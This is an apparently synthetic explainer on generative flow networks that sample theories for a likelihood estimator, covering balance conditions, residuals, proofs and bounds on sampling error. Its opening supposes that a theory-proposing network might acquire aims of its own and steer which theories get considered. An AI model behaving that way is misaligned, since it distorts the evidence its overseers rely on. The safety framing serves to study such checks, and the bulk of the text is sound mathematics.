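# Consistency checks between a network that samples theories and a network that scores them

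## A network that proposes theories and a network that scores them

Bayesian inference is a way to calculate how strongly data supports competing theories. An AI system can divide this work between two neural networks. The sampler generates theories, and the likelihood estimator (or estimator) estimates how probable the data would be if a given theory were true. When the system works as intended, the sampler generates well-supported theories more often than poorly supported ones, in proportions that follow from the estimator's numbers. For one family of samplers, generative flow networks, engineers can compute a quantity called the balance residual, which measures how far the sampler's output is from those proportions.

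AI safety researchers care about this because a network that proposes theories might acquire aims of its own and distort which theories anyone considers. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a design in which a neutral estimator judges whatever the proposing network puts forward, even "misleading or self-serving arguments". However, no estimator can judge a theory that is never proposed.

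### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, the probability of each theory before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood of a theory is the probability that the data would have come out as they did if the theory were true. Multiplying the two for every theory, and dividing by the sum of all the products, gives the posterior, the probability of each theory in light of the data:

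$$P(\text{theory}\mid\text{data}) = \frac{P(\text{theory})\,P(\text{data}\mid\text{theory})}{P(\text{data})}$$

The denominator, P(data), is that sum of products.

A high likelihood doesn't make a theory probable, though people often confuse the two. Anyone can write a theory after the fact that makes every observation a necessary consequence. Its likelihood is then 1, so only the prior can count against it. Under the prior in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a proposal for non-agentic AI, each additional bit needed to write a theory down halves its probability. Ten additional bits divide the prior by 1,024, so the longer theory ends up more probable than the shorter one only if it makes the data more than 1,024 times as probable.

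Data often fail to single out one best theory. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, give a simple example in which two quantities, X and Y, rise and fall together. In general, no amount of observation alone can distinguish "X causes Y" from "Y causes X", but the two theories predict different results when someone changes X. A method that returns a single theory has to choose between them arbitrarily, and Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, warns that decisions based on such a choice could be unsafe. With a posterior over theories, a user can average their predictions instead. If two theories explain the data equally well and one of them predicts that a drug is harmful, the average gives the drug a substantial probability of harm, whichever theory a search would have found first.

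Computing the prior times the likelihood may be easy for one theory, but the denominator, P(data), requires computing it for every theory. Suppose the theories are causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. There are 29,281 such graphs with five variables and about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> with ten. Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, put the practical limit of exhaustive enumeration at five variables. Theories in ordinary language or computer code have no maximum length, so there are infinitely many of them.

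In the two-network system, the estimator computes the likelihoods, which may be wrong. A theory's score is its prior times its estimated likelihood. Dividing each score by the sum of all scores gives the estimator's posterior, which is the distribution the sampler should reproduce. The exact posterior is the distribution given by the same prior and the correct likelihoods.

### Training once instead of searching every time

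Statisticians usually avoid computing the sum by using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk from theory to theory. Each step proposes a small change to the current theory, such as adding or removing an arrow, and accepts or rejects it by comparing the two theories' scores. The comparison uses only the ratio of the scores, so P(data) cancels. If the walk runs long enough, the share of time it spends at each theory approaches that theory's posterior probability. However, the posterior may have several modes (theories, or clusters of similar theories, with a large share of the probability). When these are small and far apart, with only bad theories in between, the walk can take exponentially many steps to get from one to another.

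Amortized inference moves this heavy computation into training. Engineers train a network once, and it then answers each query quickly without a new search. Bengio and Hu, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, compare this to a scientist who practises problem-solving for two decades and can then answer hard questions in the field much faster, without working out each one from scratch.

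Besides being fast, a trained network can use regularities that a random walk ignores. Jain and colleagues imagine a landscape in which a learner has already found three modes at corners of a regular grid. A network that learns this pattern may put probability on the fourth corner before the learner has visited it.

A trained network introduces a different kind of uncertainty about the result, because it reproduces the posterior only as well as its training allowed. It can also miss modes, though for a different reason than MCMC does. Bengio notes in *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference* that a flow network moves easily between modes because it builds each sample afresh, but that it will not discover them unless its training includes exploration. Anyone who wants to rely on a trained sampler therefore needs a way to check how good it is. For most interesting problems, the theory space is too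 large to use the obvious method, comparison with the full posterior.

### The parts of a generative flow network

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds each theory by starting with an empty one and adding one piece at a time until a special exit step ends the construction. The theory at any point, finished or partial, is called a state. Steps only add pieces, so a construction cannot pass through the same state twice. The whole sequence from the empty theory to the finished one is called a trajectory.

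The forward policy is a neural network that gives the probability of each possible next step from any state. Sampling a theory means drawing one step after another from these probabilities, and the probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

Many trajectories can end in the same theory. Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) give the example of a Lego boat, which can be built by placing the same bricks in many different orders. The probability of drawing a theory is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all the trajectories that lead to it, and there may be too many to add up. GFlowNets handle this with a backward policy, which runs the construction in reverse. For each state, it gives the probability of each step that could have led there, and so divides a finished theory's probability among its possible histories. The balance condition uses both the forward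 and backward policies to equate forward and backward flow, and it holds everywhere when the sampler is correct.

The word "flow" comes from picturing water that leaves the empty state, splits at every state in the proportions of the forward policy, and collects at the finished theories. In a correctly trained GFlowNet, the amount that arrives at each theory equals its score, so the amount that leaves the empty state equals the sum of all the scores. This sum is the total flow, Z. If each score is a prior times a correct likelihood, Z is the P(data) that nobody could compute directly. The sampler usually has to estimate Z during training, along with the policies.

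The GFlowNet literature calls the score a "reward", a word from reinforcement learning, where training pushes a system toward the highest reward. A GFlowNet is instead trained to sample theories in proportion to their scores, so a theory with a tenth of the best score should still come up a tenth as often as the best one. Training doesn't require a dataset of good theories. It consists of building theories, looking up their scores and adjusting the policies where the proportions are off. Bengio, Malkin and Jain point out that only computing power limits the amount of training, so the danger is underfitting (the network learns too little of the score function) rather than overfitting to a small dataset.

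Four theories are enough to see all of this in numbers, and the same four will serve as the running example. Call them A, B, C and D, with scores 4, 2, 3 and 1. Only the ratios between scores affect the posterior, so it does not matter that these are not probabilities. The total flow Z is 10 and the estimator's posterior is 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The sampler reaches a theory in two steps. The first step chooses a branch, either {A, B} or {C, D}, and the second chooses a theory within it. Of the 10 units of flow, 6 belong in the branch {A, B} and 4 in the branch {C, D}, which fixes what a correct forward policy must be:

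| Theory | Score | First step | Second step | Probability of drawing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.6 | 2/3 | 0.4 |
| B | 2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| C | 3 | 0.4 | 3/4 | 0.3 |
| D | 1 | 0.4 | 1/4 | 0.1 |

Only one trajectory leads to each theory here, so every backward probability is 1.

### Causal graphs as theories

Bayesian structure learning is the best-developed case in which a GFlowNet builds theories. Each theory is a causal graph over several measured variables, and the goal is a posterior over graphs given the measurements. Deleu and colleagues built a sampler for this problem, DAG-GFlowNet, which generates directed acyclic graphs (DAGs).

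The construction starts from a graph with no arrows and adds one arrow per step. Before each step, a mask rules out arrows that are already present or would close a loop, so every state is a valid causal graph. Since any state could be the finished theory, the network has to give a probability of stopping at every one. A graph with k arrows has k! trajectories, one for each order in which the arrows could have been added, so a graph with ten arrows has 3,628,800. Deleu and colleagues fixed the backward policy, for example so that each arrow in a graph is equally likely to have been the last one added, and trained only the forward policy.

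The score is a prior over graphs times a marginal likelihood. A graph specifies only which variables influence which, so the marginal likelihood averages over how strong those influences might be. For the kinds of model Deleu and colleagues used, a formula gives this average exactly and splits into one term per variable. Adding an arrow into a variable changes only that variable's term, so updating the score at each step takes little computation.

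To test whether the sampler had learned the right distribution, the group used networks of only five variables, few enough to enumerate every possible graph. They generated 20 random networks and drew 100 data points from each. For each dataset, they scored all 29,281 graphs and normalized the scores to get the exact posterior. They then compared probabilities under this posterior with frequencies in the sampler's output for three kinds of feature: a direct arrow between two variables, a directed path between them, and membership of one variable in the other's Markov blanket (the set of variables that screens it off from the rest). The probabilities and frequencies were strongly correlated for all three. This is good evidence, though a little weaker than it may look, because two distributions over graphs can agree on the probability of each arrow and still disagree about which arrows occur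 together.

With 20 or 50 variables that comparison is no longer possible, so Deleu and colleagues instead measured how close the sampled graphs came to the graph that had generated the data. A sampler could do badly on this measure even if it reproduced the posterior perfectly, because 100 data points leave many graphs plausible.

### When the likelihood also needs a network

DAG-GFlowNet has a formula for the likelihood, which most of science lacks. Jain and colleagues observe that scientific models are often simulators, which can generate outcomes but can't be used to calculate how probable a given outcome was. Theories in natural language raise a related difficulty. Suppose the theory is that a drug lowers blood pressure, and the data come from a trial in which some patients skipped doses without telling anyone. To find the probability of the trial's results under the theory, one has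 to sum over every possible pattern of skipped doses, and over everything else that neither the theory nor the data mention. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* expects this difficulty to arise at scale, and proposes training a neural network, called the likelihood estimator, to approximate the sum.

Drug discovery has already used a learned scorer, though for molecules rather than theories. Jain and colleagues describe a GFlowNet that builds molecules intended to bind to an enzyme involved in heart and respiratory disease. A docking program can simulate the binding, but it takes several minutes per molecule, which is far too slow for training. So they trained a second network on the program's results for 300,000 molecules and used its predictions as the reward. The GFlowNet therefore learned to match an approximation of the docking program, which itself approximates the chemistry.

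### Three gaps

A similar chain connects the sampler to the world when the objects are theories, and it can break in three places.

The sampler can depart from the estimator's posterior. In the four-theory example, suppose training stopped too early and the first step chooses the branch {A, B} with probability 0.75 instead of 0.6, while the second step is correct. This error in the sampler alone makes it draw A 50% of the time and C about 19% of the time, instead of the 40% and 30% implied by the scores.

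The estimator's posterior can differ from the exact posterior. Suppose the estimated likelihood of D is four times too low. D's score should have been 4, and the scores should have summed to 13. The exact posterior is therefore roughly 0.31 for A, 0.15 for B, 0.23 for C and 0.31 for D. D is as probable as A, but a sampler that matches the estimator perfectly will draw D only one time in ten.

The exact posterior can also be wrong about the world. The data may be too few, unrepresentative or of the wrong kind, the prior may be bad, or the truth may be some theory E that the sampler cannot build. In the X and Y example above, if the prior treats the two directions alike, an exact calculation can leave half of the probability on the false theory. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses separate symbols for the trained predictor, the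 Bayesian posterior it approximates and the true distribution, and states that the posterior can be mistaken. The paper's scheme has two gaps rather than three because its predictor symbol covers the output of the whole system, whereas here the sampler and the estimator can fail separately.

In one experiment, Deleu and colleagues tested DAG-GFlowNet on 5,400 measurements of proteins in human immune cells, taken under nine experimental conditions. They compared the results with a causal graph that biologists had inferred earlier. A method's score was the chance that it gives an arrow in this reference graph a higher probability than an arrow absent from it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Eaton and Murphy had previously computed the exact posterior's arrow probabilities for this problem, which scored 0.816. DAG-GFlowNet scored 0.700, and an MCMC method 0.665. A formula supplied the likelihoods,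 so there was no estimator error. The gap between 0.816 and 0.700 therefore reflects the difference between the sampler and the posterior, at least as far as this measure captures it. The gap between 0.816 and 1 reflects the difference between the posterior and the reference graph, which Deleu and colleagues caution may itself be an incomplete picture of the cell.

Of the three gaps, the balance residual measures only the one between the sampler and the estimator's posterior. It is calculated from the sampler's forward and backward probabilities, its estimate of Z, and the scores. The calculation doesn't use the correct likelihoods or any fact about the world beyond what the scores already contain. For example, when the estimator makes D four times too improbable, a sampler that draws the four theories at 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 and estimates Z at 10 has a residual of zero on every trajectory.

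## Balance conditions and what a zero residual proves

GFlowNet researchers use four balance conditions. Each one sets a flow calculated forward from the empty theory equal to a flow calculated backward from the scores. The conditions differ mainly in how much of a construction a single equation covers.

Let R(x) be the score of a finished theory x, F(s) the flow through a state s, and F(s → s′) the flow along the step from s to s′. The exit step leads to the finished theory, which counts as a state with nothing after it. In a correct sampler, the forward policy gives the step from s to s′ the probability P<sub>F</sub>(s′ | s) = F(s → s′) / F(s), and the backward policy gives the reverse step the probability P<sub>B</sub>(s | s′) = F(s → s′) / F(s′).

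### Four equations for the same flow

The first GFlowNets used flow matching, which requires as much flow to arrive at a state as leaves it:

$$\sum_{s} F(s\to s')=\sum_{s''}F(s'\to s''),\qquad L_{\text{FM}}(s')=\left(\log\frac{\sum_{s} F(s\to s')}{\sum_{s''}F(s'\to s'')}\right)^2$$

No flow leaves a finished theory, so the score R(x) replaces the sum of outgoing flows on the right side of the condition. The loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the two sides, and the other three conditions have losses of the same form. Flows near the empty theory are much larger than flows near the finished ones and would dominate training without the logarithm.

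The sums make flow matching expensive. To check a causal graph with ten arrows, the network has to compute the flow from each of the ten graphs that lack one of those arrows. Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021), in *GFlowNet Foundations*, introduced detailed balance, which avoids the sums and covers a single step:

$$F(s)\,P_F(s'\mid s)=F(s')\,P_B(s\mid s'),\qquad L_{\text{DB}}(s\to s')=\Big(\log\big[F(s)\,P_F(s'\mid s)\big]-\log\big[F(s')\,P_B(s\mid s')\big]\Big)^2$$

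Both sides are the flow along the step, calculated from its two ends. If s′ is a finished theory, R(s′) replaces F(s′).

Conditions on single states or steps can be slow to train. When the network corrects a flow near the end of a construction, the correction reaches earlier steps only as training visits them again. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, therefore proposed one equation for a whole construction, from the empty theory s<sub>0</sub> to the finished theory s<sub>n</sub> = x:

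$$Z\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_F(s_t\mid s_{t-1})=R(x)\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_B(s_{t-1}\mid s_t),\qquad L_{\text{TB}}=\left(\log\frac{Z\prod_{t}P_F(s_t\mid s_{t-1})}{R(x)\prod_{t}P_B(s_{t-1}\mid s_t)}\right)^2$$

(Most of the literature, including Deleu, cites this paper as Malkin et al., but some 2026 papers cite it as Whitammer et al., including *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026).) Trajectory balance adjusts every step of a construction at once, but its training signal is noisier because it depends on the whole of a long random path.

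Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Learning GFlowNets From Partial Episodes For Improved Convergence And Stability*, trained samplers on a compromise called subtrajectory balance. It covers any part of a trajectory, from a state s<sub>m</sub> to a later state s<sub>n</sub>:

$$F(s_m)\prod_{t=m+1}^{n}P_F(s_t\mid s_{t-1})=F(s_n)\prod_{t=m+1}^{n}P_B(s_{t-1}\mid s_t),\qquad L_{\text{SubTB}}=\left(\log\frac{F(s_m)\prod_{t}P_F(s_t\mid s_{t-1})}{F(s_n)\prod_{t}P_B(s_{t-1}\mid s_t)}\right)^2$$

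The balance condition for a single step is detailed balance, and the condition for the whole construction is trajectory balance. A trajectory of n steps has n(n+1)/2 contiguous parts. Madan and colleagues take a weighted average of the losses for all these parts, giving a part of length k the weight λ<sup>k</sup>. The combined loss approaches the detailed balance loss as λ approaches zero and the trajectory balance loss as λ becomes very large.

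| Condition | What the network has to supply | What one residual covers |
|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | Flow along every step | One state |
| Detailed balance | Flow through every state, forward policy, backward policy | One step |
| Trajectory balance | Z, forward policy, backward policy | One whole trajectory |
| Subtrajectory balance | Flow through every state, forward policy, backward policy | Any part of a trajectory |

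A wrong sampler can pass a subtrajectory balance test that checks only parts of one fixed length, longer than a single step. Deleu gives a counterexample in which the first step always leads to the same state, s<sub>1</sub>. From there, the sampler goes straight to a theory with a score of 2 half the time, and otherwise goes through one more state to a theory with a score of 1. Suppose the network estimates the flow at 4 for the empty state, 2 for s<sub>1</sub> and 2 for the extra state. Then every two-step part balances, but the sampler draws the two theories equally often when it should draw the higher-scoring one twice as often. No two-step part compares the flow at s<sub>1</sub> with the flow at the empty state, so the test misses the drop from 4 to 2. Testing single steps as well removes the problem.

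### The four theories in numbers

In the running example, theories A, B, C and D have scores 4, 2, 3 and 1. In the correct sampler, Z is 10, with 6 units of flow through the branch {A, B} and 4 through {C, D}. The tables below also show the undertrained sampler from the previous section, which chooses {A, B} with probability 0.75 instead of 0.6 and is otherwise identical. Every backward probability is 1, so the backward side of each equation is the flow at the end of the step or trajectory. Logarithms are natural.

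Detailed balance has one equation for each of the six possible steps:

| Step | Backward side | Forward side, correct | Forward side, undertrained | Residual, undertrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty → {A, B} | 6 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 | 0.22 |
| Empty → {C, D} | 4 | 10 × 0.4 = 4 | 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 | −0.47 |
| {A, B} → A | 4 | 6 × 2/3 = 4 | 4 | 0 |
| {A, B} → B | 2 | 6 × 1/3 = 2 | 2 | 0 |
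| {C, D} → C | 3 | 4 × 3/4 = 3 | 3 | 0 |
| {C, D} → D | 1 | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 1 | 0 |

Trajectory balance has one equation for each theory, because only one trajectory leads to each:

| Theory | Backward side | Forward side, correct | Forward side, undertrained | Residual, undertrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 × 0.6 × 2/3 = 4 | 10 × 0.75 × 2/3 = 5 | 0.22 |
| B | 2 | 10 × 0.6 × 1/3 = 2 | 10 × 0.75 × 1/3 = 2.5 | 0.22 |
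| C | 3 | 10 × 0.4 × 3/4 = 3 | 10 × 0.25 × 3/4 = 1.875 | −0.47 |
| D | 1 | 10 × 0.4 × 1/4 = 1 | 10 × 0.25 × 1/4 = 0.625 | −0.47 |

The correct sampler has a zero residual in every row. Detailed balance shows that the undertrained sampler's mistake is at the first step, and trajectory balance shows how that mistake affects each theory. When Z is correct, a positive residual here means the sampler draws that theory too often, and a negative one means it draws it too rarely. The squared losses are 0.05 for A and B and 0.22 for C and D.

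### From a zero residual to the right proportions

If the trajectory balance residual is zero on every trajectory, the sampler draws each theory in proportion to its score. Whitammer and colleagues prove this in five steps.

1. Pick any theory x. The probability of drawing it is a sum over all the trajectories that lead to it:

$$P(x)=\sum_{\text{trajectories to }x}\ \prod_{t}P_F(s_t\mid s_{t-1})$$

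2. Because every residual is zero, each product of forward probabilities equals R(x)/Z times the matching product of backward probabilities. Substituting gives

$$P(x)=\frac{R(x)}{Z}\sum_{\text{trajectories to }x}\ \prod_{t}P_B(s_{t-1}\mid s_t)$$

3. The remaining sum equals 1. The backward policy describes a random walk that starts at x and takes the construction apart. Since constructions never loop, the walk must end at the empty theory, and each trajectory to x is one possible route. The probabilities of all the routes add up to 1.

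4. Therefore P(x) = R(x)/Z for every theory x.

5. The probabilities of all theories also add up to 1, so Z must equal the sum of all the scores.

The first four steps do not assume that the network's estimate of Z is right; this follows from balance on every trajectory. Theories with no maximum length need extra assumptions, since a sampler might keep adding pieces forever. Hu and colleagues assume that the sum of the scores is finite and that constructions have a finite average length.

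Detailed balance leads to the same result by multiplication. Take any trajectory, write down the equation for each of its steps, and multiply all the left sides together and all the right sides together:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}F(s_{t-1})\,P_F(s_t\mid s_{t-1})=\prod_{t=1}^{n}F(s_t)\,P_B(s_{t-1}\mid s_t)$$

Multiplying the balance equations for each step of a trajectory gives trajectory balance. The flow through every intermediate state appears once on each side and cancels, so the only flows left are F(s<sub>0</sub>) = Z on the left and F(s<sub>n</sub>) = R(x) on the right. For theory A, the two steps give (10 × 0.6) × (6 × 2/3) = 6 × 4, and dividing both sides by the 6 units at {A, B} leaves 10 × 0.6 × 2/3 = 4.

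Flow matching in turn implies detailed balance. If inflow equals outflow at every state, each state has a single well-defined flow. Defining the policies as shares of that flow makes both sides of the detailed balance equation equal to F(s → s′).

When the multiplication is written in logarithms, a trajectory's residual is the sum of its steps' residuals, which can cancel. Suppose both policies are correct but the network estimates the flow through {A, B} at 5 instead of 6. The step into {A, B} then has a residual of log(6/5) and the step from there to A has a residual of log(5/6), which add up to zero. Detailed balance fails here even though the sampler is correct. Trajectory balance can also fail with a correct sampler. If the policies are correct but the estimate of Z is 20, every trajectory has a residual of log 2. Zero residuals everywhere therefore prove that the sampler matches the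 scores, but a nonzero residual can also come from a wrong estimate of a flow or of Z, so it doesn't prove a mismatch.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proof requires a zero residual on every trajectory, and zero on only some of them can hide a large error. If the same undertrained sampler instead estimated Z at 8, the forward side would be 8 × 0.75 × 2/3 = 4 for A and 8 × 0.75 × 1/3 = 2 for B. Both match the scores exactly, so someone who measured only these two trajectories would not notice that the sampler draws A 50% of the time instead of 40%. The wrong Z compensates for the wrong policy on this branch but can't also do so on the other, where the forward sides for C and D are 1.5 and 0.5, half of what they should be.

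Large problems have too many trajectories to compute the residual on each one, so training reduces the average squared residual over trajectories drawn from a training distribution. Squares are never negative, so if this average is exactly zero, the residual is zero on every trajectory with positive probability under that distribution. The theorem requires a zero residual on every possible trajectory, so the training distribution needs full support, meaning it gives each of them a positive probability. If a trajectory has zero probability, its residual can take any value without affecting the loss.

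Bengio and colleagues describe a possible failure in which a GFlowNet is trained only on trajectories that lead to known good theories, all with a score of 1. The network could satisfy the loss by sampling trajectories uniformly, which would be wrong because most theories outside the dataset should have very little probability.

A common remedy is to occasionally replace the sampler's next step with a random one. This gives the sampler full support, but some trajectories may still be too unlikely to ever be drawn. Whitammer and colleagues trained a sampler to build 120-bit sequences, in one version a single bit at a time, with a random step 0.05% of the time. If the sampler strongly avoids every bit of some sequence, only random steps can produce it, and its probability falls to about 10<sup>−432</sup>, so no training run would ever include it. Even when the distribution has full support,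 a measured average covers only the finite number of trajectories drawn.

The guarantee also requires the flow into each finished theory to be set to that theory's score. Suppose a sampler picks one of two branches with equal probability, then one of two theories in that branch with equal probability. Let the flow be 10 at the empty state, 5 at each branch and 2.5 at each theory. Every step satisfies detailed balance, but the sampler draws all four theories equally often, whatever their scores, because conservation of flow only makes the policies and flows consistent with each other. Trajectory balance includes the score, R(x), in its equation. With flow matching and detailed balance, engineers must separately set the final flows to the scores. If they let the network learn those flows instead, a zero residual no longer guarantees that the sampler follows the scores.

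A smaller requirement is that all scores are positive, because the logarithm of a ratio is undefined if either side is zero. A theory that the data rule out completely would have a score of zero. For flow matching and detailed balance, Bengio and colleagues allow a small constant δ to be added to both sides of the ratio, which also makes the loss less sensitive to small flows. Suppose a theory has a score of 0.001 and the flow that reaches it is 0.005, five times too much. The residual is log 5, or 1.61. With δ = 0.01 it drops to log(0.015/0.011), or 0.31. It is therefore better to calculate the residual without δ when checking improbable theories, wherever their scores are positive.

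### Freedom in the backward policy

In the running example, each theory has only one possible history. Suppose instead that a sampler builds causal graphs about crop yield from two possible arrows, one from fertilizer and one from rain. It must add at least one arrow and may add both, in either order. The theories "fertilizer only" and "rain only" each have a score of 2, and "both" has a score of 6, so Z is again 10.

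The scores determine the total flow into "both" but not how it splits between the two routes, which depends on the backward policy. If that policy gives each order a probability of 1/2, then 3 of the 6 units pass through the fertilizer state and 3 through the rain state. Another 2 units stop at each of these states, so each has a flow of 5. Dividing the flows gives the forward policy, in which the sampler starts with each arrow half the time and adds the other with probability 3/5. For any fixed backward policy with positive probabilities, the same calculation derives the flow through every state from the scores, so only one forward policy can be correct.

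A different backward policy might send 5 of the 6 units through the fertilizer state and 1 through the rain state. The forward policy then changes, but the distribution over theories doesn't:

| | Backward shares 1/2 and 1/2 | Backward shares 5/6 and 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| Start with fertilizer | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Then add rain | 3/5 | 5/7 |
| Start with rain | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Then add fertilizer | 3/5 | 1/3 |
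| Draw "fertilizer only" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Draw "rain only" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Draw "both" | 0.6 | 0.6 |

When engineers train the backward policy together with the forward policy, training may settle on either column or on any of infinitely many others, all with a zero residual everywhere. Two correct samplers can therefore disagree at every step, so comparing their forward policies is not a good test of either. The order of construction is also a poor guide to the evidence. In the right-hand column, the sampler starts with fertilizer 70% of the time, even though fertilizer and rain each appear in 80% of the theories it draws.

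Learning the backward policy doesn't weaken the check, because training can't adjust it to compensate for a bad forward policy. Bengio and colleagues point out that the backward probabilities at each state must add up to 1, so a learned backward policy can redistribute a theory's flow among its histories but can't change the total. Suppose the sampler starts with each arrow half the time but adds the second with probability 0.8, so that it draws "both" 80% of the time instead of 60%. With Z at 10, the forward side is 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4 for each of the two routes. To balance a score of 6, the backward policy would need a probability of 2/3 for each route, and these add up to more than 1.

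Engineers can choose the backward policy to make training easier. Whitammer and colleagues compared fixed and learned backward policies on grids where the sampler starts in one corner, increases one coordinate at a time and decides when to stop. On a 64 × 64 grid, the samplers with a learned backward policy converged much faster, although both kinds eventually reached the same low error. The learned ones tended to take all their steps in one direction before taking any in the other. The researchers suggest that a network can represent this pattern more precisely than the complicated, position-dependent probabilities that a uniform backward policy requires.

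### Detailed balance in Markov chains

Bengio and colleagues took the name "detailed balance" from the theory of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. MCMC, the random walk from theory to theory described in the previous section, is an example. If π(x) is the probability of theory x under the target distribution and T(y | x) is the probability of moving from x to y, the condition is

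$$\pi(x)\,T(y\mid x)=\pi(y)\,T(x\mid y)$$

A walk over A, B, C and D proposes each of the three other theories with probability 1/3. It always accepts a move to a higher score and accepts a move to a lower score with probability equal to the ratio of the lower score to the higher. When the walk's probabilities match the target, moves from A to C occur at a rate of 0.4 × 1/3 × 3/4 = 0.1, and moves from C to A occur at a rate of 0.3 × 1/3 × 1 = 0.1. The rates are equal in both directions for every other pair too, so the probabilities stay at the target.

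The same rule T appears on both sides of this equation. A GFlowNet needs a separate backward policy for the reverse direction, because its forward policy can only add pieces. Deleu observes that this makes the condition closer to "skew" detailed balance, which some irreversible MCMC methods use and which also involves two transition rules. He likens flow matching to global balance, in which the total traffic into a state equals the total traffic out of it, even if the traffic between individual pairs of states doesn't balance. He likens trajectory balance to the Kolmogorov criterion, which tests whether a chain is reversible by comparing the product of its transition probabilities around each loop in both directions.

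The acceptance rule in MCMC guarantees detailed balance, so nobody has to measure it. A GFlowNet has to learn balance through training, and a neural network trained for a finite time will usually achieve it only approximately.

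## How much sampling error a small residual allows

Using the balance residual to check a trained sampler requires knowing how far a sampler with small residuals can be from the estimator's posterior.

Most of the relevant theorems measure this distance as total variation distance (TV), which is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions. If P(x) is the probability that the sampler draws theory x, and π(x) is the theory's probability under the estimator's posterior, then

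$$\text{TV}(P,\pi)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-\pi(x)|$$

TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no theory in common. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of theories. Suppose TV is 0.1 and theories on which a drug is harmful have a total probability of 30% under the estimator's posterior. The sampler then draws such a theory between 20% and 40% of the time.

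Suppose the sampler in the running example has trained longer than the undertrained one above and now chooses the branch {A, B} with probability 0.7 instead of 0.6. Its second step is correct, and Z is 10.

| Theory | Estimator's posterior | Sampler | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.467 | 0.154 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.233 | 0.154 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.225 | −0.288 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.075 | −0.288 |

The absolute differences add up to 0.2, so TV is 0.1. With billions of theories, we can't compute this sum and have to bound the error from the residuals instead.

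### Surplus flow at one point

In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) add a surplus flow δ to a perfectly balanced network. The surplus passes through one state into one of its children, s\*, and is then divided, in any proportions, among the theories that can be built from s\*. The total flow rises from Z to Z + δ.

Their simplest case is a regular tree in which every unfinished state has g children and every theory takes h steps. There are g<sup>h</sup> theories, all with the same score, and the surplus enters one child of the empty state. Then

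$$\left(1-\frac{1}{g}\right)\frac{\delta}{Z+\delta}\ \le\ \text{TV}\ \le\ \left(1-\frac{1}{g^h}\right)\frac{\delta}{Z+\delta}$$

The formula is easiest to understand by treating the sampler as a mixture. A fraction δ/(Z + δ) of its draws comes from the surplus, and the remaining draws follow the target exactly. If S(x) is the share of the surplus that ends at theory x, then

$$P(x)-\pi(x)=\frac{\delta}{Z+\delta}\,\big(S(x)-\pi(x)\big)$$

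TV is therefore δ/(Z + δ) times the distance between S and the target. That distance is smallest when the surplus spreads evenly over all the theories below s\*, which together hold 1/g of the target probability, and largest when the whole surplus ends at one theory.

Theorem 1 of the paper extends this to any construction graph and any positive scores. Let D be the set of theories that can be built from s\*. Then

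$$\frac{\delta}{Z+\delta}\Big(1-\sum_{x\in D}\pi(x)\Big)\ \le\ \text{TV}\ \le\ \frac{\delta}{Z+\delta}\Big(1-\min_{x\in D}\pi(x)\Big)$$

TV reaches the lower limit when the surplus is divided in proportion to the scores, and the upper limit when it all goes to the least probable theory in D. The upper limit holds because a sum of absolute differences is a convex function of how the surplus is divided, so it is largest when one theory receives all of it.

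In the running example, a surplus of 3.33 into {A, B} raises that branch's share to 9.33/13.33, or 0.7. Here δ/(Z + δ) is 0.25, the branch holds 0.6 of the target, and its less probable theory, B, holds 0.2. TV must therefore lie between 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 and 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. TV is 0.1 because the second step divides the surplus correctly between A and B. If the sampler sent the whole surplus to B, it would draw B 40% of the time and TV would be 0.2.

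From these bounds, da Silva and colleagues conclude that a violation near the start can do more damage than one near the end. They argue partly that the upper limit grows with the number of theories below the violation, but this effect is modest. In a tree with two children per state, the factor 1 − 1/2<sup>h</sup> only rises from 0.5 towards 1. The amount of flow matters much more, because a residual measures a ratio, and the same ratio produces a larger surplus where more flow passes.

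Take a tree with two children per state, ten steps and 1,024 theories with a score of 1 each. A first step carries 512 units. If a surplus makes that flow 20% too large, δ is 102.4 and TV is between 0.045 and 0.091. A last step carries only 1 unit, so a 20% surplus there is 0.2 and TV is about 0.0002. When the flows beyond the fault are estimated correctly, both faults show up as the same residual, log 1.2 or 0.18. (If the surplus has the same size in both places, the early fault is no worse. A surplus that enters a single theory at the last step can't spread out, so it already causes the maximum damage.)

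The group used this result to reweight the detailed balance loss, dividing each step's loss by the number of theories that can still be reached after it. This gives early steps less weight, to stop them from dominating the loss. Training converged faster on two of four tasks and about equally fast on the other two. However, when Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues tried this weighting on a four-dimensional grid with 16 positions per side in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026), the estimated TV was 0.94, compared with 0.14 for ordinary detailed balance. The position of a fault matters, but nobody has yet shown how training should best account for it.

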